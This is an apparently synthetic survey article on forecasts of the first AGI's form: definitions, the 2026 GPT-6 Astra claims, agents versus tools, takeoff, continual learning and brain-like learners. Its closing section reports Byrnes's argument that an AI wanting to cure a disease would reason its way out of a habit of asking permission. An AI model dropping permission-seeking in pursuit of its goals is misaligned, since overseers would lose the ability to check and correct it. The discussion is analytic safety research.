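# Forecasts of What Artificial General Intelligence Would Look Like When It First Arrives

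## What the forecasts disagree about

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do roughly the full range of cognitive tasks that people can do. Most public argument about AGI is about when it will arrive, but there are also forecasts of what form it will take, going back about sixty years. Some forecasters expected one self-contained agent. Others expected many copies of one model working side by side, or a network of specialised systems that has general ability only as a whole, which is now called patchwork AGI. Forecasters also disagreed about whether the first AGI would improve slowly or explosively.

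The idea of artificial general intelligence predates the term. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed that a machine should count as intelligent if a person exchanging written messages with it could not tell it from a human. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would soon "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics". Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* cites his forecast along with the later "coffee test", in which a machine has to make coffee in a stranger's home. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who wrote of systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can take over wherever an operation would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, came up with the same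 phrase in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper, and Ben Goertzel used it as the title of a book.

### Definitions of AGI

Any definition of AGI has to specify which tasks count and which people the system must match at them. Small changes to either can shift the arrival date substantially.

In *Position*, the paper that introduced Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) reviewed nine earlier definitions and proposed a grid in place of a single threshold. One axis is breadth. A system is either narrow or general, and a general system can do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The other axis is performance compared with people. An Emerging system equals or slightly beats an unskilled person. A Competent one reaches the 50th percentile of adults who have the relevant skill, an Expert one the 90th and an Exceptional one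 the 99th, while a Superhuman system outperforms everybody. A general system must perform at a given level on most cognitive tasks to be rated at that level, so it can be Competent overall and superhuman at a few things. In September 2023 they rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging AGI.

The grid also shows how much the older definitions differ. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that language models were already AGI because they could attempt tasks in so many domains and languages. Morris and colleagues place that standard at Emerging and Legg's own definition, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do, at Competent. They place the definition in OpenAI's charter, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", two levels higher, at Exceptional. Three people using these definitions could agree on what every model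 can do and still name three different models as the first AGI.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that is at least as versatile and proficient in its thinking as a well-educated adult. It measures this with ten abilities, each worth 10 percent of the total, taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 percent and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 percent. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but both models got zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep new information from recent experience. Hendrycks and colleagues warn against reading too much into the total, since a system that scored 90 percent overall but zero for memory storage would still have a kind of amnesia.

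How to add up the scores is therefore a choice too. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) varies an exponent, *p*, that controls how far a weak ability drags down the total. For ten ability scores *x*₁ to *x*₁₀, each between 0 and 1, the average becomes

AGIₚ = ((*x*₁ᵖ + … + *x*₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/*p*)

With *p* = 1, the formula is the ordinary average, and GPT-5 scores 57 percent. With *p* = ½, the same ten scores give 49 percent. As *p* approaches zero, the formula approaches the geometric mean, which is zero because one of GPT-5's scores is zero. The argument for a low exponent is that a person with an extreme deficiency in one ability usually has serious trouble functioning, whatever their other scores.

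Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, have a different list of ten faculties, including attention, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking) and social cognition. They would compare a system's score on each faculty with the scores of a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. A system above the median on all ten would match at least half the sample on each. So far this is only a protocol. The paper's profiles describe hypothetical systems, and good tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition are scarce.

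Definitions by economic value have awkward consequences, although they look more practical because economists already know how to measure output. Morris and colleagues point out that some intelligent activity has no clear price, and that a system earns money only after somebody deploys it, which law or custom may prevent. A machine could then be capable of the work for years without counting as AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues object that narrow products can also be enormously valuable, such as the iPhone, which earned billions without being intelligent. They mention reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had considered defining AGI by a threshold of $100 billion in profit. Their own measure concerns "human-level" AI, and they use a separate term, Replacement AI, for a system that does almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, including physical work.

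Another approach is to define AGI by how quickly a system learns rather than by what it can already do. ARC Prize, the foundation behind a well-known series of puzzle tests, defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

| Definition | What counts | Whom the system must match | Verdict on particular systems |
|---|---|---|---|
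| Morris and colleagues, "Competent AGI" | Most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills | The median adult who has the skill | No public system in 2023 |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten cognitive abilities, equally weighted | A well-educated adult | GPT-5 at 57 percent |
| Burnell and colleagues | Ten cognitive faculties | A representative sample of adults with secondary education | No scores yet |
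| OpenAI's charter | Most economically valuable work | Humans, otherwise unspecified | No set test |
| ARC Prize | Efficiency at acquiring new skills | Humans, across any skill they can learn | GPT-6 Astra: progress, but no claim of AGI |

### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reports that at a briefing before the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that the term no longer had contractual consequences, as it once had in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a plainer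 remark, "I think we're there", along with an invitation to readers to decide for themselves. It gives OpenAI's definition of AGI as "generally smarter than humans", which is vaguer than the one in its charter.

Within days Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". Huang has a commercial interest in the claim, since OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's chips, with another 400,000 to come (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). It was his second such announcement of the year, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*; he based the earlier one on the popularity of AI agents. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, dismissed AGI on a podcast as "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI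 says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

Some of those who said AGI had arrived used an explicit definition. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, Forrester analysts judged Astra by a definition they had published thirteen months earlier and concluded that it qualified, at the lowest of their four stages.

Researchers interviewed by Information Age were unconvinced, for different reasons. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, expected people to find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at". Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, said that calling a system generally smarter than humans requires specifying which humans, at what, and with which tools and memory. She considered the charter's definition no better, because what counts as economically valuable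 depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward.

The most systematic response came on 10 September from the AGI Society, a scholarly association that runs an AGI conference and journal. The society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) first notes that neither Brockman nor Huang had given a definition, test or threshold. It then compares Astra's published results with tests that researchers have proposed over the decades, including Turing's imitation game, the coffee test, robot students, employment tests and measures of how long a task an AI can finish alone. Astra scored very high on some benchmarks and middling on others, with 97.6 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench. Nobody had run Astra on many of the older tests, and the entries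 for the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, which asks whether a machine can originate something its designers cannot account for, rely on earlier GPT models. The comparison also includes ten tasks by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who would take success at eight as strong evidence of generality. Marcus had cited these tasks in reply to Huang.

### Why no test settles it

Morris and colleagues did not offer a benchmark in 2023 because nobody can list every task that a general intelligence could do. A tester can show that a system falls short by finding something that people typically do and it cannot, which is the kind of challenge Walsh had in mind, but no similarly short test can show that a system is generally intelligent. They could only suggest a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks. They declined to say what share of the tasks a system would have to pass, but guessed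 that it would be very high and below 100 percent, since people fail at some tasks too.

Better testing would reduce some of the practical problems. Companies sometimes train models on material close to the test questions, so Burnell and colleagues want private questions, outside auditors, and human volunteers working under the same conditions as the machine. Even a test without these problems covers only a limited range of tasks. ARC Prize declined to call Astra an AGI after the model had solved nearly all of ARC-AGI-3, pointing out that the benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. Walsh thinks there will probably never be a single test for AGI, because the intelligence it would have to measure is general.

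Even with perfect measurements, people would still disagree about what to measure. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) tests the strong claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance, and failed under those that require a set of capabilities, a full psychometric profile or efficient learning. Economic definitions gave no answer without evidence that AI was replacing labour, and a last position rejects yes-or-no answers. The individual verdicts tell us little about Astra, because the evidence came from 2024 and 2025 and Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone. The disagreement between definitions is more informative, because they were all applied to the same evidence. More capable models will satisfy more of the definitions,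 perhaps eventually all of them, but until then the answer can depend on which definition a person chooses.

### The questions inside a forecast of form

A forecast of what the first AGI would look like is made up of separate predictions, and a forecaster can be right about some and wrong about others. Readers can check many of these predictions against existing systems without first agreeing that AGI is here.

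The most troublesome disagreement is about what counts as part of the system. A language model alone is a large set of numerical weights that turns an input into an output. Developers usually wrap it in a scaffold, or harness, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. They can run many copies of one model at once, or join different models into a multi-agent system, in which several agents work on shared or connected tasks. An orchestrator, which can be a program or a model, often splits up the work and combines the results. People may also take part. The grid in Morris and colleagues has a square for general ability that comes from people working through software, with Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace as its example.

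Test results depend on what counts as part of the system. Astra scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3 in one harness and 99.9 percent in another. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, tools included, because companies often do not disclose how the parts fit together and the parts may not be separable anyway. They acknowledge a drawback, which is that a model then seems to grow more intelligent when someone improves its harness, as if a person became cleverer on picking up a calculator. The AGI Society is stricter and does not automatically credit Astra with an ability spread over two systems. Within days of Astra's launch, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. By OpenAI's account, a stronger internal model generated the proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. Someone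 who had predicted that AGI would arrive as a network of systems might count this episode as a success for the forecast.

The forecasts also disagree about whether the system will act or only answer questions. An agent is, loosely, an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by choosing and carrying out actions, but Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition. OpenAI stresses that agents accomplish tasks independently on a user's behalf, while Anthropic stresses that the model directs its own process and use of tools. Lassiter and Bent prefer to treat agency as a matter of degree, along five dimensions: interaction with an environment, learning, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and consistency over time. Morris and colleagues rate autonomy separately from ability. Their autonomy scale runs from AI as a tool, through consultant, collaborator and expert,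 to a fully autonomous agent. They argue that greater ability makes higher levels of autonomy possible but does not force anyone to use them. A machine that only answered questions could therefore be AGI by their standard, but not by OpenAI's charter, which includes autonomy in its definition.

Forecasts also disagree about how even the first AGI's abilities would be. Researchers call a system jagged when it is superhuman at some tasks and poor at others that people find easy. GPT-5, whose ten scores range from full marks to zero, is a clear example. How jagged the first AGI would be depends partly on how AGI is defined. If AGI requires every ability to reach the human level, a jagged system qualifies only when its weakest ability does, and by then it may be far beyond people at most other things. If human-level ability at "most tasks" is enough, the first AGI arrives sooner and with conspicuous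 gaps.

The forecasts also disagree about continual learning, which means lasting improvement from experience after training has ended, as when a person learns on the job. Burnell and colleagues note that many current systems learn only during training or within the material in front of them. Developers work around this by letting a model keep notes, search documents or reread a very long record of its work. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and expect them to fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman says that notes have gone "unreasonably far" and treats whether memory is stored in the model's weights or in a scratchpad as a detail. Performance on long tasks would do more to settle the dispute than where the memory is stored.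 The location of memory would still affect the form AGI takes, because copies of a frozen model stay interchangeable apart from their notes, while copies that each learned in their own weights would become different from one another and eventually look more like a population of individuals.

A forecast also has to state or assume how many developers would have AGI at the start, because one project far ahead of its rivals is a different situation from several companies arriving within months of each other. Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI wants to build "one AGI, one system", but that describes OpenAI's own product rather than the number of developers with AGI. Forrester's analysts say that both Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable deserve the AGI label, so by their definition at least two developers had AGI by the autumn of 2026.

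### How fast it would improve

Forecasters have disagreed most sharply about takeoff, the period after AGI arrives in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days. Later writers often use "slow" for much faster takeoffs than Bostrom did, so the terms are unreliable without a number.

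The main reason to expect a fast takeoff is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. If each round comes sooner or achieves more than the one before, progress accelerates into an intelligence explosion, an idea the mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965. This depends on whether AI gets better at research faster than the remaining problems get harder, and on whether research can proceed without waiting for computing power, experiments or people. Hendrycks and colleagues reserve the name Recursive AI for a system that can carry out the whole cycle of AI research and development without human input, and they list it separately from AGI. Partial versions already exist. According to Siegler, OpenAI's Aidan Clark said that earlier models played a significant role in supervising Astra's training. That process still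 involved human researchers.

The end point of a takeoff is superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people, or whole organisations of people, at nearly all cognitive tasks. Bostrom distinguished three forms of it. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds organised so that together they far outperform any existing group, as a research community outperforms a lone scientist. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and thinks much better, an advantage that more time or colleagues would not easily make up; Bostrom compared it to people's advantage over other animals. The same distinctions help describe the first AGI, which could be one model running at high speed, a million copies dividing up a project, or a single model with better ideas than any person. These would be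 different systems to build and to predict. Bostrom also argued that any of the three forms could eventually develop the technology to create the others, so even a correct forecast of the first form may not describe the one that lasts.

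## Arguments that the first AGI will be a single agent

The oldest forecast of AGI's form is a single machine. The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine, and Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

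Good assumes a single machine, but his argument would work without that assumption. A thousand cooperating programs that outperformed every person at design could also design their successors. His argument therefore supports expecting acceleration more than it supports expecting one agent. There is also a gap between his definition and his conclusion. No single person designs a modern computer chip, so a machine could be better than any one engineer and still fall well short of the industry it would have to outdo. Later writers gave reasons to expect a single agent, drawing on economics, the history of AI research and the human brain.

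### Agents and tools

In the early 2010s Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that AGI would probably be a tool rather than an agent. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides what to do. An agent would make the same calculation and then act on the result. Programmers can usually separate the calculating from the acting, so Karnofsky thought people could have most of the benefits of AGI without giving it any power to act.

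The essayist Gwern Branwen (2016), in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argued that tools would lose to agents for two reasons. One is economic. A tool needs a person to approve and carry out its answers, and the person becomes the slowest part of the process. Suppose that people's work takes up a share *h* of the time a task needs, and the machine does the rest *s* times faster than before. By Amdahl's law, a standard result in computing, the whole task speeds up by

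1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

which can never exceed 1/*h*. If the human part takes half the time, even an infinitely fast machine only doubles the speed. People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, they at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later they picked from the computer's suggestions. By about 2007, Gwern writes, games increasingly turned on the human partner's mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced mouse click.

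Gwern's other reason is that agency also makes a system better at answering questions. An agent can choose which parts of its input to concentrate on, how long to keep computing, which examples to learn from and which experiments to run. The gains can be large. For example, suppose a system has to find the point on a line where the correct label changes from "no" to "yes". If it learns from random examples, the number it needs to bring its error down to ε is roughly proportional to 1/ε. If it can choose which point to ask about, it can halve the remaining interval each time, so the number of questions grows only with log(1/ε). For an error of one in a thousand, that means about ten questions instead of about a thousand examples. Gwern also points to DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, which began by predicting the moves of human players and became superhuman only after it played against itself.

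The best agent should at least match the best tool, because an agent can always decline to act, which makes it a tool. Gwern says this short proof holds only if the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless and looks far enough ahead for exploration to be worthwhile. Agents are also harder to build, may need much more computing power to train, and sometimes learn less from each example.

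The argument about intelligence relies on too broad a definition of action. A network that chooses which words in a question to weigh most heavily has not acquired a goal in the outside world. Developers could build in all these internal choices and still have a system that only answers questions, as Karnofsky expected. Only the economic argument gives them a reason to let the system act in the outside world, and neither argument is a reason to expect one agent rather than a million. Eric Drexler accepted that trial-and-error learning was spreading through AI and still expected an economy of narrow, task-bounded services.

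Gwern's forecast has been about half right. Language models acquired most of their breadth by predicting text in a fixed collection, though Gwern had expected far less from systems that learn from static data. Developers then gave the models tools and sold them as agents, much as the economic argument predicts. Karnofsky was right that a very capable system could start out as a tool, but he wrongly expected developers to keep it that way.

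### General learning and the transfer of skills

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards), made an argument about AI methods that many people read as an argument about the form AGI will take. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) wrote that the biggest lesson of seventy years of AI research is that general methods that use more computation win in the end, by a large margin. Researchers tend to build in what they know about a problem, which helps for a while. But computing power keeps getting cheaper, and a method that simply searches or learns on a larger scale eventually overtakes theirs. Matuschak, in *Rich Sutton*, lists chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision as examples.

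Sutton also warned against building in simple human ideas about the contents of minds, because those contents are endlessly complex. He argued that researchers should build in only the methods by which a system can discover such things for itself. If he is right, one large system that learns everything would overtake an AGI that engineers assemble from language, planning and vision parts. The division into parts is itself human knowledge, and systems that relied on such built-in knowledge have fallen behind before.

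The argument for a single general agent also needs the premise that skills learned together improve each other. If learning to program makes a model better at planning or law, one model trained on everything should beat a collection of specialists, each trained only on its own field. If skills improve each other very little, the specialists may be just as good and cheaper to run. There is decent evidence for some transfer between skills. A critic in the discussion under *Foom and Doom 1* (an essay discussed below) notes that language models trained on miscellaneous public code get better in all kinds of other contexts. This suggests that broad training helps, but it doesn't show that the finished product has to be one general model, since a developer can train broadly first and specialise afterwards.

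The Bitter Lesson may not count against multiple agents, because a system could learn its own division of labour. Sutton warns against structure that people impose, but a group of agents that learns by trial and error how to split up work is also a general method that benefits from more computation. It's also unclear how widely the lesson applies. The economist Brad DeLong raised this question when he reprinted Sutton's essay in 2025. Most jobs, unlike chess and Go, have no simulator that can generate unlimited practice.

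Continual learning may even favour many specialised models over a single agent. Baseten's *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era* (2026) argues that a model that keeps learning will have to specialise. A language model's working memory grows with every word it reads and soon takes up more space than the model itself. To keep learning, the model has to move what it has learned into its weights, which gets harder as the range of things it must remain good at grows. Baseten runs AI models for other companies and stands to gain from a world of many specialised models, but the trade-off is real. Even an AGI that started as one general learner might have split into many specialised models a year later.

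### A compact, brain-like learner

Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on AI safety and the algorithms of the brain, expects AGI to come from a learning algorithm that nobody has discovered yet. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) says that people can write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without a higher intelligence stepping in to keep the project on track, which language models could not do at the time. He does not count an AI as AGI until it can do the same, and he doubts that language models ever will, whatever scaffold or extra training developers give them.

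The human brain shows that some algorithm can produce general intelligence. Byrnes attributes most of human intelligence to the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which consists of about 100 million repeating units with broadly similar structure and begins with almost no knowledge. The genome has to hold the instructions for the whole brain, and evolution changed those instructions only modestly after the human and chimpanzee lineages split. Yet people with the same brain design later invented farming, science and rockets. Byrnes infers that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" which language models lack, and that their developers make up for its absence with enormous amounts of computing power and engineering.

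Byrnes guesses that a human-level system of this kind could run on something like one gaming graphics card, and could train on it from scratch with about a thousandth of the computing power that developers were using to train language models in 2022. Once the method did anything impressive, superintelligence would be only 0 to 30 person-years of research away, which would take between zero and two calendar years. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario based on language models, puts the same gap at millions of person-years. Byrnes thinks superintelligence could arrive without recursive self-improvement, and before the developers had released a product. AGI would then come from one small project and one design, although it would soon become what he describes as an army of a million fast copies.

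Byrnes argues that the last stretch will be short because whatever lets a brain-like learner reach human level will also take it past that level with little extra effort. Language models learn mainly by imitating human text, which quickly takes them to roughly the level of existing human knowledge and then stops helping. A brain-like learner would instead have to work its way up, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned chess and Go purely by playing against itself.

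His critics mostly attack this step, and their objections don't depend on language models leading to AGI. The critic in the discussion under *Foom and Doom 1* expects weak versions of any new method to come first. Somebody would run an inefficient version on a huge cluster, probably combined with a language model, and it would automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card. AlphaZero also supports his case less than it seems to. The same critic estimates that going from a skilled human player to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times more computing power, and the field as a whole took many years to pass through the human range in both chess and Go. Another commenter points out that evolution can only build a brain through changes that are each useful at the time, so partial versions of the brain's algorithm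 ought to be useful too.

Byrnes replies that partial versions may well exist, but that they will impress nobody because language models will already do everything they can do. He also doubts that imitation would help a brain-like learner, since a person who hears an unfamiliar remark asks what it means, whereas a language model in training learns to repeat it. The critic answers that people do learn from each other's examples, and that developers would find some way to use so much human data. The critic's argument seems stronger here, because even a clumsy hybrid would be worth a great deal of money, which would give companies good reason to try one.

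It is also unclear why anyone should find the algorithm soon. A commenter on the *Foom and Doom 1* post observes that neuroscientists have not found it even though their field is old, so if language models stalled, there would be no particular reason to expect something much better within five or ten years. Byrnes compares the problem to the Riemann hypothesis, which was then unproved despite a million-dollar prize, but whose proof might turn out to be elegant and just hard to find. In November 2026, a proof was found with the help of AI. This fits the idea that long-unsolved problems can suddenly be solved, but it also strengthens an objection Byrnes had set aside, that existing AI might find the new algorithm before people do. In that case, the first AGI might be a language-model system that goes on to invent the brain-like learner.

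### Experience and world models

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) also expect progress from imitating people to run out, but they draw a much less dramatic conclusion. They argue that high-quality human data is nearly used up and that it cannot contain theorems nobody has proved yet. Their example of what comes next is DeepMind's AlphaProof, which learned from about a hundred thousand formal proofs and then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker. David Silver led much of DeepMind's work on Go and has since left to found a company, Ineffable Intelligence (*Learning from experience*, 2026).

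The agents they describe would differ from a chatbot in four ways. Each would have one long stream of experience and retain what it learned over months or years. It would act through computers and instruments as well as conversation. It would learn from measurable results, such as a user's resting heart rate or exam marks, instead of a person's opinion of an untested answer. And it would plan with a world model, which predicts the effects of the agent's actions.

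This is a forecast of individual agents, but not necessarily of a single one, since copies that learned from different users would diverge. Silver and Sutton believe that existing technology, with the right algorithms, is a strong enough foundation, so they don't expect a long wait for a discovery about how the brain works. They do expect the time needed to gain experience in the physical world to slow learning, a limit that Byrnes's account leaves out. Byrnes thinks a brain-like system could train to adult level in a couple of weeks, but a system learning from a two-year drug trial would have to wait two years for the results.

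Silver and Sutton's account is weakest on how to choose rewards. In *Experience Is More Than Reward*, Deniz asks which observations should become rewards, and which should take priority when they conflict. A fitness assistant that learns only from heart rate might score well on that measure without satisfying the user. Silver and Sutton propose a second layer of learning, in which the system gradually adjusts how it selects and combines measurements based on the user's satisfaction. They present this only as a sketch, and Deniz is right that it leaves the details open. The gap matters for their forecast because AlphaProof had a proof checker that was always right, and very little ordinary work has an equivalent.

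Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, proposes an agent built around a world model in the 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. He observes that people and animals need little practice to learn a new task, and attributes this to knowledge of how the world works that they pick up mainly by watching. His proposed agent learns to predict what will happen in terms of abstract features, leaving out details that nobody could predict, and then searches for the actions whose predicted outcome minimises a cost function. LeCun also argues for a single system by suggesting that people have one world-model engine, which they reconfigure for each task, so that what they learn in one situation is available in all the others.

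LeCun's design has separate modules for perception, prediction, cost, memory, action and overall control, and a follower of Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" would ask why an engineer should choose those six. LeCun could answer that nearly all of them learn their contents, so people supply only the outline. The harder question is whether language models, which now train on images, video and the results of their own actions, already form such a world model without anyone designing it. If they do, LeCun could be right that an AGI needs a world model but wrong that it needs a new architecture.

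### Telling a new learner from a larger language model

Byrnes has proposed an experiment that would help settle this. In the discussion of his post *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), he imagines training a language model on data with all linear algebra (the mathematics of matrices) removed, along with everything that depends on it. The model then gets a shelf of linear algebra textbooks and unlimited room for notes, but its weights stay fixed. Byrnes strongly predicts that the model would fail to answer hard questions that go beyond the books, which a capable person could answer after some weeks or months.

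Byrnes bases this on how language models compute. A model passes each token, roughly a piece of a word, through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only the results of the layers before it. In linear algebra, understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication first. Learning the earlier ideas changes a person's brain, so they can build on those ideas as they read on. The model uses the same weights for every token, so Byrnes thinks the whole chain of understanding has to fit into a single pass through the layers.

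A defender of language models replies that a model can write down its intermediate results and read them back. A model with *L* layers that writes *T* tokens can carry out up to *L* × *T* steps in sequence, although it can pass on its results only one token at a time. Byrnes answers that these notes are just more textbook material, and that a note on eigenvectors doesn't help a reader who can't understand it. The defender thinks reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations that suit its own early layers, but concedes that this might be messy and very inefficient. This limitation might not matter, because AI research already has a rich stock of concepts, and a model might automate most of it without learning anything as deep and unfamiliar as linear algebra was to its inventors.

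Nobody had run the experiment when Byrnes proposed it, and indirect evidence has since weakened his case. In the spring of 2026 he could cite mathematicians who agreed that language models had not come up with useful new concepts. AI has solved famous problems since then, which makes it harder to believe that models fail whenever a problem is unfamiliar. But a proof can come from combining known ideas in a new way, so these successes don't show whether a model with fixed weights can master a new field. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 doesn't show this either, because the rules of a small game are much shallower than a branch of mathematics.

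The two views also differ on things that would be visible without a special experiment.

| What to observe | If language models scale to AGI | If AGI needs a brain-like learner |
|---|---|---|
| Learning a field absent from the training data | Fixed weights, textbooks and notes are enough | The system has to change its weights as it learns |
| Computing power behind the first AGI | Large data centres | Perhaps one gaming graphics card |
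| Warning beforehand | Years of increasingly useful products | An obscure method becomes superhuman within about two years |
| An unfamiliar robot | Developers, or other AIs, first do the research and training | The same system learns to control it within hours |
| Running a company alone | Human help shrinks steadily to nothing | Language models go on needing people to step in |

A result between the two is quite possible. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has said there is some evidence that continual learning is less difficult than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that somebody would solve it "in a satisfying way" in 2026, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. *Prosaic Continual Learning* more modestly forecasts that better notes and longer memory would become quite useful during 2026 and 2027. Other researchers are looking for ways to change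 the weights themselves with little compute. In February 2026 the Tokyo laboratory Sakana AI published a method in which a second network takes in a document and immediately produces a small adjustment to the model's weights, approximating the effect of ordinary training. Byrnes does not accept this as real continual learning. But if a series of such additions enabled a language model to pass the linear algebra test, it would be hard to say whether it was still the old kind of system or a new one.

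### The substitute worker

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that by about 2027 AI would take the form of a "drop-in remote worker", a single agent that a company would take on much like a new employee. The agent would read the company's documents and messages, use the same software as everyone else, and work alone for weeks to finish a project.

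One argument is that an AI that works like an employee would be easier to fit into a business than an ordinary software tool. A business benefits from a tool only after people redesign their work around it, which is slow and tedious. A new employee requires no redesign, because the work is already divided into jobs that one person can do. Aschenbrenner concluded that companies might never make full use of the weaker models. By the time they had reorganised, an AI that could work as an employee would be available and they could put it into existing jobs, so the economic effect might arrive as a jump.

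The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, uses the same comparison to explain why AI had not yet had a larger effect. He blames missing capabilities, and calls the common explanation, that new technology spreads slowly, an excuse. He quotes Byrnes's question about skilled immigrants, who find their place in an economy almost at once; a true AGI should be able to do the same. By this reasoning, if companies have to rebuild their procedures around an AI, it is not yet a substitute for a worker.

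An AI system that substitutes for a worker could consist of many agents. The employer sees a name, an email address and finished work. The work could come from one model or from an orchestrator and fifty specialists, and the employer might neither know nor care which. The argument from jobs is therefore useful for predicting the interface, but it provides almost no evidence about how many agents are behind it.

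Jobs may also not keep their present form for long. They suit people, who can do one thing at a time, need sleep, and take years to train. There is no reason for an AI that can copy itself for an afternoon to fill one post for eight hours a day. Advanced chess is a small example of how quickly the division of labour between people and machines can change once the machines improve. Aschenbrenner's defenders can reply that this change will come later, because the first AGI will have to enter the companies that exist when it arrives. That seems right for the first year or two, but Patel himself describes actual AGI as billions of minds on a server that copy and merge what they learn, which is very different from a new employee.

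The substitute-worker version of the forecast also depends on continual learning more than any other version, because new employees become valuable by getting to know the customers, the code and their colleagues' habits. Notes may be enough to replace that learning in an office that already writes everything down, but they will help less where important knowledge has never been put into words.

### Whether the parts of a mind become one agent

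Even a system that looks like one agent may contain parts that work against each other, as people's minds seem to. Some doubters think this is unavoidable in anything complex. A mind with a great deal of memory and many skills will probably have specialised parts, because passing everything through one central point is slow. Something then has to set priorities among the parts, and it can go wrong. For example, it might give most of the system's time to a part that works out the details of an experiment, and that part might carry on long after the details have stopped mattering. The other parts can't correct the mistake unless they can influence the priorities, but any part with that influence can use it to keep itself in charge. Human minds have evolved over a very long time, and plenty of people still fail to pursue their own goals. The first superintelligent AI might likewise be too divided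 to carry out a long plan.

Byrnes gives three reasons why someone might expect the opposite, and considers all of them valid but not conclusive. First, competition between AIs favours those that pursue their goals single-mindedly. Second, training favours the same trait when developers reward results. Third, an AI's own desires compete with each other, as he discusses in *Foom & Doom 2*. Imagine an AI that wants to cure a disease and also habitually asks permission. When it thinks about how to change itself, wanting the cure gives it a reason to drop a habit that causes delays. The habit concerns only how to act now, so it gives the AI no reason to keep the habit in future. After enough reflection, only the AI's goals about the future remain.

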